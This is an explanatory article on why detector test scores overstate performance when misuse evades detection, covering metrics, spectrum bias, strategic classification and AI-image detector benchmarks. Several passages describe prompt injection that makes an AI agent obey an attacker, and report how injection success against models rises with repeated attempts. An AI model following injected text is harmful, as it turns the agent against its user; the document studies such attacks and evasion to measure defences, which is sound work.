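# How Far Detector Test Scores Hold When Misuse Is Made to Evade Detection

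## What a detector's test score measures

A detector scores items for misuse or for being AI-made and flags any item whose score passes a set level, called the threshold. Schools run detectors on essays, news desks on photographs, and banks on card payments. Developers of AI agents (programs that use a language model to browse, send messages and operate software for someone) run detectors on incoming web pages and emails to catch prompt injection. Prompt injection is text planted in the material an agent reads to make the agent follow the attacker instead of its user.

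Companies and academic researchers publish test scores for these systems. They run the detector on a collection of items for which they already know the correct answers, then count how many it gets right and wrong. How well the score predicts performance outside that collection, such as on the essays a school receives next term, depends on how the testers gathered their items and how hard people try to evade the detector. A published score can therefore be much higher than performance in use. It can also be lower, if the testers gave their imagined attacker knowledge that no real attacker has.

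### From item to flag

Suppose a fact-checking desk runs a reader's photograph through a detector. The detector resizes the photograph, computes numerical features from its pixels and returns a score between 0 and 1, say 0.42. It would flag the photograph if the threshold were 0.4 but not if it were 0.5. The score isn't necessarily a probability, since nobody has shown that 42% of photographs with that score are fake.

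Detection products report their scores in different ways, so comparing them requires conversion. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, put 36 image detectors on one scale. TruthScan, a commercial service, returns a score from 0 to 100, which they divided by 100. Neural Defend, another commercial service, runs several checks on each image, and they took the highest result. They then applied a threshold of 0.5 to every detector. General-purpose AI models that accept images often give only a verdict of real or fake, so there is no threshold to adjust.

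A detector's test score can leave out files that the detector could not process. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which tested detectors on media that circulated in 2024, excluded such files from each detector's results, for instance when the detector found a face in too few frames. This is a reasonable way to compare detectors, but in use a fake that gets no score normally gets no flag either, so the detection rate on scored files can be higher than the rate on all files.

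### The measures

Take an invented test on 1,000 essays, of which an AI system wrote 50. At a threshold of 0.5 the detector produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases (AI-written) | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Innocent items (human-written) | 19 | 931 | 950 |

Most published figures come from these four cells.

- The detection rate is the share of true cases that the detector flags: 40 of 50, or 80%. Papers also call it recall, sensitivity or the true-positive rate.
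- The miss rate is the share of true cases that it does not flag, here 20%. It always equals one minus the detection rate.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent items that it flags: 19 of 950, or 2%. Medical papers usually give specificity, which is one minus this.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases: 40 of 59, or 68%.
- Accuracy is the share of all items that it sorts correctly, 97.1% here.
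- Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of innocent items left unflagged: (80% + 98%) / 2 = 89%.

Plain accuracy can mislead when a test set has many more items of one class than the other. A detector that flagged nothing would score 95% on these essays, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%. The set in *VendorBench-100* holds 79 fakes and 21 real images, so a detector that flagged everything would score 79%. One open-source detector, listed as dima806_ai_vs_real, nearly did so, flagging all 79 fakes and 19 of the 21 real images, for an accuracy of 81%. TruthScan flagged 28 of the fakes and none of the real images, for an accuracy of 49%. TruthScan ranks higher on balanced accuracy, with about 68% compared with about 55% for the open-source detector.

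AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the essays, pairing each of the 50 AI-written texts with each of the 950 human ones gives 47,500 pairs, and AUC is the share in which the AI text scored higher, with ties counting half. The name stands for "area under the curve" because AUC also equals the area under a plot of the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves.

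A detector can have a high AUC and a low detection rate. In the July 2026 test, TruthScan had an AUC of 0.923 but detected only 35% of fakes at a threshold of 0.5. Hive, another commercial service, had an AUC of 0.900 and a detection rate of 30%. Both services ranked most fakes above most real images, yet scored the majority of fakes below 0.5. A lower threshold would have caught more fakes, but it is hard to estimate from 21 real photographs how many more false alarms it would have caused.

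Moving the threshold does not always help, though. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) built a detector for images that someone has subtly altered to fool an image classifier. Against one kind of attack on photographs of house numbers, its AUC was 0.715. At the threshold where 5% of innocent images set off a false alarm, it caught 2.4% of the altered ones. Flagging 5% of images at random would have caught more. The altered images tended to score higher than innocent ones but rarely as high as the top 5% of them, which is the range that matters when false alarms must be rare.

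Neither AUC nor balanced accuracy depends on how common the true cases are. Precision does, heavily. If p is the share of true cases, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

With a detection rate (D) of 80% and a false-positive rate (F) of 2%, precision is 68% when one essay in twenty is AI-written and 17% when one in two hundred is. PR-AUC, the area under a plot of precision against the detection rate, summarises this trade-off over all thresholds and suits problems such as payment fraud, where true cases are rare. Guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to p, the share of true cases, rather than 0.5. A PR-AUC of 0.4 would therefore be excellent if one payment in a thousand were fraudulent, but worse than guessing if half were. PR-AUC figures are not comparable between test sets with different shares of true cases.

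Overstatement is the detection rate on the published test minus the rate in actual use, at the same threshold. If the essay detector catches 80% in the test and 55% in a school, the overstatement is 25 percentage points. A fall in AUC is a warning sign, but it cannot be converted into an overstatement because it does not show how much the detection rate changed at the threshold in use.

### Where the true cases come from

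The detection rate is an average over whatever true cases the testers collected, which can be of four kinds. Convenience samples are cases that testers chose because they were easy to get, such as output from plain prompts or from accounts that announce AI content. Circulating samples are cases found in actual use, whether or not the maker tried to avoid detection. Evasive samples are cases that the maker produced or altered to pass detectors in general, without feedback from the detector under test. Adaptive attacks are cases that the attacker revised based on that detector's responses or internal workings.

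| Origin | AI text | AI images | Payment fraud | Attacks on AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | Essay from a plain prompt | Picture straight from a generator | Fraud record from a simulator | Injection from a published list |
| Circulating | Essay a student handed in and later admitted to generating | Fake news photograph that a fact-checker traced | Charge that a cardholder disputed | Injection found on a live website |
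| Evasive | Essay put through a humanizer, a commercial tool that rewrites AI text so that detectors judge it human | Generated picture altered with public editing tools | Theft split into smaller payments | Injection worded like ordinary page content |
| Adaptive attack | Essay revised until the tested detector passes it | Picture adjusted according to the detector's scores | Payments changed after the bank blocks some | Injection rewritten after each block |

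Two recent image test sets show the difference. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited pictures that had circulated, found by following news events and online claims. Many had been presented as evidence for something that never happened. *WildFakeToolBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains evasive samples, made by altering 105 generated images with 156 processing tools drawn from public forums, software repositories and photography tutorials. Evasive samples are less distinct from an adaptive attack than the table suggests, because a tester who tries many alterations on each image and keeps whichever one the detector misses has already given the attacker feedback from the detector.

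The rows of the table are not in order of difficulty. People often sent media to TrueMedia.org, the checking service behind *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, because they could not tell whether it was real, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that their collection holds a larger share of difficult items than earlier sets did. A fake may have spread because it deceives people. Such a picture can be harder for a detector than a crude one altered with an editing tool, even if its maker did not consider detectors at all.

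Selection can also make a circulating sample too easy, since nobody has a random sample of the fakes that were never discovered. Earlier collections of deepfakes "in the wild" came from searches for media labelled "deepfake", so they are close to convenience samples even though they are described as circulating. *WildAIGC-Bench* includes only pictures with a source documenting how someone made or altered them, so it favours fakes that could be traced.

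A static test uses attack samples that were fixed before the detector was tested and do not change in response to it. It can include evasive samples but not an adaptive attack, which changes in response to the detector. If testers save the successful attacks and run them against a different detector, they are using evasive samples again, because those attacks were not adapted to the new detector.

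### Ordinary change and evasion

A detection rate can fall between test and use even when nobody is trying to evade the detector. New generators leave different traces from the ones a detector learned. Platforms compress uploads, people add captions or share screenshots instead of original files, and the subjects change with the news. Yu and colleagues measured a small part of this on 126 AI images that had circulated inside posts or collages. At a threshold of 0.5, AIDE, a detector from 2025, flagged 12% of the images as found and 35% after the researchers cropped away the surrounding material.

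Medical researchers have known about unrepresentative test cases for much longer. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, argued that many diagnostic tests had looked promising and then proved valueless partly because the studies included too narrow a range of patients, who were either clearly ill or clearly healthy. The name "spectrum bias" came later, according to Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. They give the example of a pregnancy test tried out at an antenatal clinic, where nearly everyone is either definitely pregnant or very likely not. The wider community also includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy, who are close to the test's cut-off and whose results it gets wrong.

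In their hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has a detection rate of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 3% in a study that compares infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with orthopaedic patients. In the general population, the same test has a detection rate of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 8%, so the study overstates the detection rate by 25 percentage points. If one patient in ten has the infection, a doctor who relies on the study believes a positive result is right 78% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. *Liquid Biopsy and Nonendoscopic Biomarkers for Precision Early Detection of Esophageal Cancer* (2026) still describes spectrum bias as central to the gap between early studies of cancer markers and performance in real screening.

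Ransohoff and Feinstein also warned that a test looks better than it is unless the true diagnosis is made independently of it. Deepfake research has the same problem. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, when Chandra and colleagues could not determine from sources whether an audio clip was real, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed. They acknowledge that their audio labels are therefore correlated with existing detectors.

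The medical comparison does not cover evasion, because bacteria do not learn how a test works and change to avoid it. Spammers do something close to this. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) pointed out that existing methods for handling data that changes over time did not allow the change to be "a function of the classifier itself". It proposed treating detection as a game between the detector and an adversary with constraints of its own. Altering a message takes the spammer time or money, and a message altered so far that it no longer sells the product is useless to them.

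They tried the idea on a naive Bayes spam filter, a common type that adds up the evidence from each word. The test collection held 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list, and the threshold reflected a judgment that blocking a legitimate message was ten times as bad as letting spam through. On unaltered mail, the filter missed 94 of the spam messages, a detection rate of 80%. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. False alarms stayed at 2 throughout because the spammer had no reason to alter legitimate mail, so an operator who watched only the false-alarm rate would not have noticed the failure.

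The same researchers simulated ordinary change by training the filter on one mail collection and running it on another, and the results were only marginally worse. This test used one pair of collections and one old type of filter, so it does not establish that evasion generally does more damage than ordinary change, but it shows how much the two effects can differ on the same task. Retraining on recent data can repair the harm from ordinary change, at least until the data change again, but it gives an adversary reason to adapt again. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, with the spammer adding words each time, the filter's performance never settled. Words that made spam look innocent in one round became suspicious in the next, the spammer dropped them, and they came to look innocent again.

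Fraudsters face similar choices. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper with the same title, describes a fraudster who learns that one huge transaction is likely to be caught and switches to smaller, more frequent ones. This fraudster has to learn what gets caught, whereas the spammer in the 2004 experiment knew the filter completely, down to the weight of every word. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) objected that this was unrealistic and studied an attacker who has to find out about the filter before evading it. A detection rate of zero against an all-knowing spammer is best read as a worst case, since using it as a forecast would understate the filter's performance.

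By 2010, the gap between tests and use was clear in computer security. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why researchers had built so many machine-learning systems for detecting network intrusions while operators ran so few of them. They attributed this partly to evasion, but more to the serious consequences of errors, the wide variety of normal network traffic, and the shortage of usable test data, since the field's two standard public datasets were about a decade old.

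## How evasion changes the share of misuse caught

Evasion can lower a detection rate even when the detector itself stays the same, because it changes the mix of cases that the detector meets. Say that a share w₁ of true cases comes from people who make no attempt to hide them, and that the detector catches a fraction D₁ of those. A share w₂ comes from people who use a humanizer, and the detector catches D₂ of those. Other kinds of actor follow until the shares add up to 1. The detection rate in use is the weighted average

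D = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + w₃D₃ + …

Suppose a detector catches 99% of plain cases and 4% of evasive ones, and one true case in ten is evasive. Then D = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.895, or 89.5%. If the published test contained only plain cases, it overstates the share caught by 9.5 percentage points. The detector misses 10.5% of all cases instead of 1%, and evasive cases account for 9.6 of those 10.5 points. Raising the rate on plain cases to 99.9% would add only 0.8 points to the overall rate, while raising the rate on evasive cases to 50% would add 4.6.

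More generally, if the test has shares t₁, t₂ and so on, and the detector catches each kind equally well in the test and in use, then

overstatement = (t₁ − w₁)D₁ + (t₂ − w₂)D₂ + …

The result can be negative. On a test with only evasive cases, this detector would score 4%, which understates its performance by 85.5 points. To use the formula, an operator needs D₂ and w₂. For rewritten text, D₂ depends on the tool and the detector, and there are only rough estimates of w₂.

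The same averaging explains spectrum bias in medical tests, which is worst when the way researchers find patients is related to what the test measures. Tuberculosis studies often enrol people who come to a clinic with symptoms. These people tend to carry more bacteria, which makes the disease easier to detect, so *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* warns that the detection rate may fall substantially in community screening. Convenience samples of AI text have a similar problem, because output from a plain prompt is likely to keep the traces that detectors rely on.

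### What reviewers see

With innocent items included, the example has 100,000 items, of which 5,000 are true cases. The detector flags 1% of the 95,000 innocent items, producing 950 false alarms. The table shows how the results change as the evasive share grows.

| Evasive share of true cases | Detection rate | True cases missed | Items flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
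| 0% | 99% | 50 | 5,900 | 83.9% |
| 10% | 89.5% | 525 | 5,425 | 82.5% |
| 30% | 70.5% | 1,475 | 4,475 | 78.8% |
| 50% | 51.5% | 2,425 | 3,525 | 73.0% |

When the evasive share rises from zero to 10%, misses increase more than tenfold, but precision falls only from about 84% to 82%. Reviewers who see only flagged items would have little reason to suspect the increase in misses. Only 20 of the 5,425 items in their queue are evasive, so if they estimated the evasive share from the misuse they confirm, they would get about 0.4% instead of 10%.

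Evasion would leave reviewers with about 8% fewer flags. They would see almost exactly the same number of flags, and the same precision, if nobody evaded and the number of true cases dropped from 5,000 to 4,520. An operator could easily take the drop in flags as proof that the detector was deterring misuse.

Evasion raises the share of true cases among the items the detector did not flag from about one in 1,900 to about one in 180. With evasion, a random check of 1,000 unflagged items would find five or six true cases on average, provided the reviewers can recognise them without the detector's help.

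### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also get past a detector by trying repeatedly. If the detector has a 0.99 probability of catching each attempt, regardless of how the others turn out, the chance that it catches all of 100 attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore about 63%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derive the general formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, where p is the probability that each one does.

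Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. If an attacker sends 100 identical copies to a detector that always gives the same item the same score, either all of them pass or none do, so the chance that any copy passes stays at 1%. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) makes the same point about computer worms and botnets, which usually fail on every attempt against a given target if they fail on one.

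Most real cases are somewhere in between. If one attacker in ten has material that passes 10% of the time and the others have material that never passes, the average attempt still succeeds 1% of the time. After 100 attempts each, nearly all the attackers with usable material have got through, but they make up only about 10% of all attackers. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the average success rate can rise much more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula for one target suggests, because a few very difficult targets keep the average down.

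Tests of prompt injection against AI agents show this kind of dependence. They measure how often an attack changes the agent's behaviour, not how often a detector misses one, but the arithmetic is the same. In its July 2026 system card for the model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that a single attack on OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time and that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 38%. In another test, Opus 5 operated a computer without additional safeguards and with its extended reasoning on, and 0.54% of attempts succeeded, with 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. All the successes came from one scenario, whereas about nine scenarios would have had at least one if the successes had been spread evenly and independently.

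Dependence can also help the attacker. Once one item passes, the attacker can send more like it, and the detection rate for the rest of the campaign may then be close to zero. Lohn models an extreme case in which a defence stays broken after its first failure.

Account bans limit the number of attempts. If every caught attempt ends the attacker's campaign, only the first attempt matters, and the chance of success is 1%. If a caught attempt leads to a ban with probability b, the chance of getting one item through before a ban is

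0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99b),

which is about 9% when b is one in ten. Lohn's own calculation gives bans more credit than they deserve. It imagines 100,000 attackers facing 15 defences in a row, each of which takes an average of 20 attempts to break, with a 5% chance of discovery at each failed attempt, and puts the chance of any breach below 5%. But it treats every attacker as needing the average number of attempts. Some will be lucky and need far fewer, and when the number is allowed to vary, the same assumptions give a chance of about 99%.

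A ban also matters less if the attacker can open another account. The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) reports that researchers tracking the market for fake accounts found services selling phone verifications for throwaway numbers, typically for less than 30 US cents each. If every caught attempt led to a ban, an attacker would need 100 accounts on average to get one item past the detector, or less than $30 in verifications. The University of Cambridge now publishes daily prices for more than 500 platforms, so an operator can estimate this cost. Replacing a bank account that required identity documents would presumably cost much more.

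### Who chooses to evade

So far the evasive share has been a fixed number, but people choose whether to evade, and the detector influences that choice. Let L be what someone loses if the detector flags their item, including both the benefit they wanted and any penalty. They expect to lose D₁L if they do nothing to hide it and D₂L if they evade. Evasion also has a cost, c, which may be money, time or damage to the item itself. It is worthwhile when

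(D₁ − D₂)L > c.

A better detection rate on plain cases therefore makes evasion more attractive. Suppose L is $10 and an operator replaces a detector that catches 60% of plain cases with one that catches 99%, while both catch 4% of evasive cases. The benefit of evading rises from $5.60 to $9.50, so anyone for whom evading costs between those amounts now has a reason to start. The new detector still catches more misuse overall unless many people switch to evasion. If nobody evaded the old one, the new one does worse only when more than 41% of cases are evasive. Evasion can also become more attractive as a detector becomes better known, because people share what works against it, which lowers c.

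The academic study of this problem is called strategic classification, after a paper by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*. They describe a game between Jury, who designs a classifier, and Contestant, who wants to be accepted by it. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant changes a rejected item only if some change that would get it accepted costs less than 2. This is the inequality above for a detector that catches every plain case and no successfully altered one. The model makes several assumptions:

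- Jury publishes the classifier first and does not revise it afterwards.
- Contestant knows the classifier exactly, and both players know what every change would cost.
- Contestant always chooses the change with the best payoff.
- The correct answer depends on the original item, so rewriting an AI essay doesn't turn it into a human one.

Hardt and colleagues show that, under a broad class of assumptions about how hard it is for Contestant to move, Jury can do nearly as well as possible by making the classifier stricter by the most that Contestant would find worthwhile to move. If evaders can lower a detector's score by at most 0.2, an operator who wants to catch everything that started above 0.5 sets the threshold at 0.3. Innocent people with scores between 0.3 and 0.5 then have to alter their work to avoid a flag. In the model they do so, and the classifier remains accurate. A real student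 who wrote an essay unaided may not know to do this, so the same threshold could cause many false alarms.

They tested the approach on 7,076 posts from Apontador, a Brazilian review site, half of them spam. They assumed a large penalty to the spammer for removing a web link, since the post may be useless without it, and a small one for changing the number of words. Their classifier did better than a standard one even when the simulated spammers altered their posts only slightly and the assumed penalties were partly wrong. But the experiment involved no real spammers, and the researchers describe their penalty values as "rather arbitrary".

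The least realistic assumption is probably that evaders know exactly how the detector works. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which people were paid to use their phones as a high earner would. High earners made more outgoing calls and sent fewer texts. Participants who did not see the scoring rule often did the opposite. Those who saw it moved closer to what it rewarded, though their responses were still noisy. Keeping a detector secret may therefore reduce successful evasion for a time, but Hardt and colleagues warn that details can leak and that outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions.

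Operators can also make evasion riskier. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds audits, which catch a faked claim with some probability and impose a penalty. In its example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a claim. The least costly way to fake one is to misstate their assets, at a cost of 0.2. Being caught instead of accepted costs them 2. If audits catch 5% of fakes, misstating assets costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 in total, so the applicant still fakes. If audits catch 40%, it costs 1.0 and the applicant earns the credential. The switch happens at 20%, where the expected loss from being caught equals the 0.4 saved by faking. A detector that catches only a minority of evasive cases can therefore deter evasion if the consequences are serious enough.

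Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that when people differ in how much they stand to lose, the best uniform audit rate deters only some of them. A detector can also withhold a verdict on borderline items. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) finds that this can discourage manipulation when altering an item is already fairly difficult, because the actor has to change it further to get a clear pass.

Deterrence can lower the detection rate even as it reduces misuse. In the example with 5,000 true cases, suppose half of the 4,500 plain actors give up and the 500 evaders continue. The evasive share rises from 10% to 18%, although nobody new has started to evade, and the detection rate drops from 89.5% to about 82%. Total misuse falls by 45%, and the detector misses slightly fewer cases.

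A detector can also increase the activity it is meant to reduce. In *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026) model writers who decide how much of a task to give to an AI system and how much to edit the result. Some writers who would otherwise avoid AI because of its stylistic quirks start using it when a detector is introduced. The detector also penalises such quirks in their own writing, so they have to edit them out either way and may as well use the AI's better arguments. This can happen however severe the penalty is, but not if editing is impossible or if the feature the detector looks for improves the writing. Jagadeesan and colleagues, like Hardt and colleagues, assume that people know the exact threshold.

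Some evidence suggests that writers respond to informal detection, but it is hard to interpret. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) finds that "delve" and "intricate" became less common in research paper abstracts after March and April 2024, around the time researchers publicly identified them as signs of AI writing. Jagadeesan and colleagues found that, in computer science abstracts from 2013 to 2025, many more style words rose and then fell in use in the last three-year window than in any earlier one. They note that newer AI models may simply use those words less.

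*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, favours that explanation. Of 17 words associated with AI, 11 were more than twice as frequent by 2024 as in 2021–2022, and seven of those had dropped below their earlier level by 2026. The researchers argue that writers who were hiding AI use would have abandoned all the words. This isn't conclusive, since people may avoid only the words they have heard about. Either way, a detector that relied on "delve" would have caught less AI text by 2026.

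### Weighting by harm

The detection rate counts a $5 theft and a $50,000 theft equally. To measure the share of harm that a detector catches, multiply each kind of case by its average harm, h:

harm-weighted detection rate = (w₁h₁D₁ + w₂h₂D₂) / (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂).

In the example where one true case in ten is evasive, the detector catches 89.5% of cases. If an evasive case does ten times as much harm as a plain one, the detector catches only 49% of the harm. If an evasive case does a tenth as much harm, the detector catches 98% of the harm.

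Whether evasive cases are more or less harmful than others depends on the kind of misuse. People with more to gain have more reason to evade detection, and in payment fraud the thief's gain is roughly the victim's loss, so evasive cases may well be more harmful. For student essays, there is no obvious link between gain and harm. Evasion can also reduce the harm of each case, as when a fraudster splits one large theft into many small payments, although the total stolen may be the same. If a spammer deletes a malicious link to get past a filter, the message that arrives does little damage.

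The harm done by each miss also determines whether to count attempts or whole campaigns. If each spam message that gets through is a small nuisance, 100 independent messages with a 1% miss rate do about one message's worth of harm on average, so the miss rate per message is a fair summary. But if one successful prompt injection is enough to empty someone's bank account, the relevant figure is the 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through at the same miss rate.

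## AI images: laboratory sets, circulating fakes and altered copies

Testers usually evaluate an image detector on a mix of ordinary photographs and images they made themselves with a few generators, so they know for certain which images are fake. Since 2024, tests on circulating fakes and on images altered to beat a detector have become more common. Detectors catch a smaller share of fakes in both kinds of test, though there is much more evidence for free, open-source detectors than for commercial services.

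### Fakes that people sent in for checking

Chandra and colleagues collected the images in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* mostly from people who already doubted their authenticity. Journalists and fact-checkers could submit files to TrueMedia.org from April 2024, and the general public from September. X users could submit posts by tagging a bot, and the team added posts that X's Community Notes, a crowd-sourced fact-checking feature, had flagged as possibly manipulated. After removing duplicates and images without a realistic face, the team had 1,208 fake and 767 real images, along with 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio.

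A team of seven labelled the collection by looking for the original source or a published fact-check. Where they found neither, they could label an image fake if it showed at least three visible signs of AI generation, such as waxy skin or merged fingers. They dropped images they could not decide on, which tends to exclude untraced fakes with no visible flaws, and those may be the hardest to detect.

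The team ran three open-source detectors for each medium, without retraining them, and compared the results with those on the test sets from the papers that introduced the detectors. They report average relative falls in AUC of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. For images, the average AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.54. Guessing gives 0.5, so a detector that started at 0.97 would be no better than guessing after a fall of 48%, and a fall of 45% means almost complete failure. Averaging the figures for individual detectors reproduces the reported falls for audio and images, but gives a fall of about 41% for video, from 0.93 to 0.55.

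The detection rates of the three image detectors did not all fall.

| Detector | Detection rate, original tests | Detection rate, circulating images | False-alarm rate, circulating images |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFD (2023) | 67% | 99.9% | 99% |
| DistilDIRE (2024) | 98% | 87% | 83% |
| NPR (2023) | 94% | 29% | 22% |

NPR's original tests overstated its detection rate by 65 points. UFD's original tests understated its detection rate by 33 points, but only because UFD later flagged nearly every image as fake, including 99% of the real ones. Overstatement figures should therefore be reported with the false-alarm rate.

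Commercial detectors did much better. Chandra and colleagues tested 22 models from seven companies, using the versions available in December 2024, and withheld the names under their contracts. The best video model detected 77% of fakes with an AUC of 0.79, and the best audio model detected 84% with an AUC of 0.93, though the audio labels depended partly on commercial detectors. The main results and the supplement disagree on which image model was best. One of the two detected 71% of fakes with an AUC of 0.90, and the other detected 79% with an AUC of 0.88. Their precision implies false-alarm rates of about 1% and 4%, so part of the difference in detection is probably due to where each company set its threshold. No commercial model reached 90% accuracy in any medium. The study gives no laboratory scores for these models, so it can't be used to measure how much the companies' published tests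 overstated their performance.

The team also fine-tuned the open-source detectors (continued their training on new examples) with 60% of the collection and tested them on the other 40%. UFD reached an accuracy of 63%, barely above the 61% that a detector would get by calling every image fake. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports 81% accuracy and an AUC of 0.89 for the same basic approach on the same split. The leading commercial model had scored 82%.

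Much of the improvement came from tuning. For one network, changing only the size of the training steps raised accuracy on a small validation set from 64% to 85%. But Castaneda and colleagues also trained the whole network, whereas UFD's original design trains only a final layer on top of a fixed network, so better settings don't fully account for the 81%.

The re-run removes most of the apparent gap between open-source and commercial image detectors on this collection. It does not explain the fall in AUC from 0.97 to 0.54, because those detectors had not been trained on these images. The retuned detectors were trained on 1,161 images collected in the same year and through the same channels as the test images. To get a similar benefit, an operator would have to collect and label circulating fakes itself, and do so again as the fakes changed.

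Scores on a fixed collection can also rise as the collection ages. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, tested a detector from their own company, BitMind, on the same images. Its April 2026 version had an AUC of 0.915, slightly above the best commercial score from December 2024. But the fakes dated from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how well a 2026 detector handles 2026 fakes. A more useful test compared successive versions of the detector on images from generators missing from the earlier version's training data. The earlier version had an AUC of 0.842 and a later one 0.902. Some of the gap between performance in tests and in use therefore comes from the detector's age, and regular retraining can reduce it.

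### Fakes found by following the news

To collect images for *WildAIGC-Bench*, published in October 2026, Yu and colleagues started from events and claims rather than users' suspicions. They scheduled AI models to search news outlets, fact-checking sites and social media posts for candidates, and another automatic step drafted a label for each image. Human reviewers then checked that the evidence concerned that particular image, since a genuine photograph can accompany a false story. The team chose the 600 fakes without using an AI-image detector and added 638 photographs of related subjects.

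The researchers tested 24 configurations. Ten were visual detectors, which compute a score from the pixels. Six were specialist models that process both images and language and have extra training in spotting fakes, and eight were general-purpose AI models that accept images. The researchers also ran the visual detectors on eight other test sets, using the same threshold of 0.5. The difference in detection rate between those sets and the 600 fakes therefore estimates how much the test sets overstate detection, provided that the 600 fakes resemble those a detector encounters in use.

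The ten visual detectors had detection rates 21 to 70 points lower than their averages on the other eight sets. Rounded figures for six of the detectors are shown here. ITW-SM, one of the eight sets, contains AI images from social media accounts and communities that openly share them.

| Visual detector | Average of eight sets | ITW-SM | News-event fakes | Fall from average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
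| DRCT (2024) | 51% | 60% | 30% | 21 |
| AIDE (2025) | 53% | 43% | 21% | 31 |
| DDA (2025) | 80% | 85% | 38% | 42 |
| B-Free (2025) | 80% | 89% | 36% | 44 |
| OmniAID (2026) | 86% | 95% | 31% | 55 |
| PE-518 (2026) | 93% | 88% | 23% | 70 |

DRCT had the smallest fall, but it caught only about half the fakes to begin with. PE-518, which Yu and colleagues built from a general image network, had the largest. It had the highest average detection rate of the ten detectors on the eight older sets but ranked seventh on the new one. Choosing a detector by its average on the older sets would have worked no better than choosing at random, and perhaps worse.

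PE-518's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.57, while its false-alarm rate hardly changed, from 2.7% to 1.7%. A badly placed threshold does not explain this result, because with an AUC that low, lowering the threshold would add false alarms almost as fast as it added detections.

Compression by social media platforms isn't a sufficient explanation either. The images in ITW-SM had also been on social media, yet the ten visual detectors caught an average of 69% of the fakes there, compared with 28% of the news-event fakes. The two collections differ in how the testers found the fakes. Testers can easily label images from an account that says it posts AI content, but the owner of such an account tends to post pictures that show off what a generator can do. Someone who makes a small edit to a photograph to deceive people has no reason to post it there.

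One picture in the collection shows a shopfront from which someone removed two parked vehicles. According to the newspaper Dazhong News, the edited photograph was submitted as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared. Fakes like this are usually discovered only when a reporter finds the original or the maker admits to the edit. None of the 24 detector configurations both accepted the original photograph and flagged the edited one.

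The collection has 20 such edits with known originals. In 17 of the pairs, most configurations classified both versions as real. PE-518 scored the edit higher than the original in nine of the 20 pairs, about what chance would give, and at its threshold it classified both images correctly in none of them. DDA scored the edit higher in 14 pairs but classified both images correctly in only five. The two scores in a pair often fell on the same side of 0.5, and the threshold that would separate them can differ from one pair to the next. Deshmukh and colleagues also describe small AI edits made on a phone as the hardest of the eight kinds of fake in *VendorBench-100*. They argue that the unedited part of the picture pulls the whole image's score towards "real".

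But small edits can't account for the whole fall. Most detectors of all three types missed the same 96 fakes, including fully generated scenes such as an invented tower near the Taipei 101 skyscraper. Some test sets also predate the newest generators. The published detection rates pool edited and fully generated images, so they don't show how much each cause contributed.

The general-purpose models did best, catching 52% of the fakes on average with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%, compared with 28% and 11.6% for the visual detectors. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best balance, catching 60% with a false-alarm rate of 1.6%. The general-purpose models relied partly on what surrounded the image. On the 126 fakes that came inside a post or collage, cropping lowered their average detection rate by 13 percentage points and raised that of the visual detectors by 5. In 12 posts, cropping removed both the text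 of the claim and a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark, and the general-purpose models' detection rate fell by 45 points.

The general-purpose models may also have been trained on some of these fakes, or on articles debunking them, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the results. They did not run these models on the other eight sets, so it is unknown how far those sets would have overstated the models' performance.

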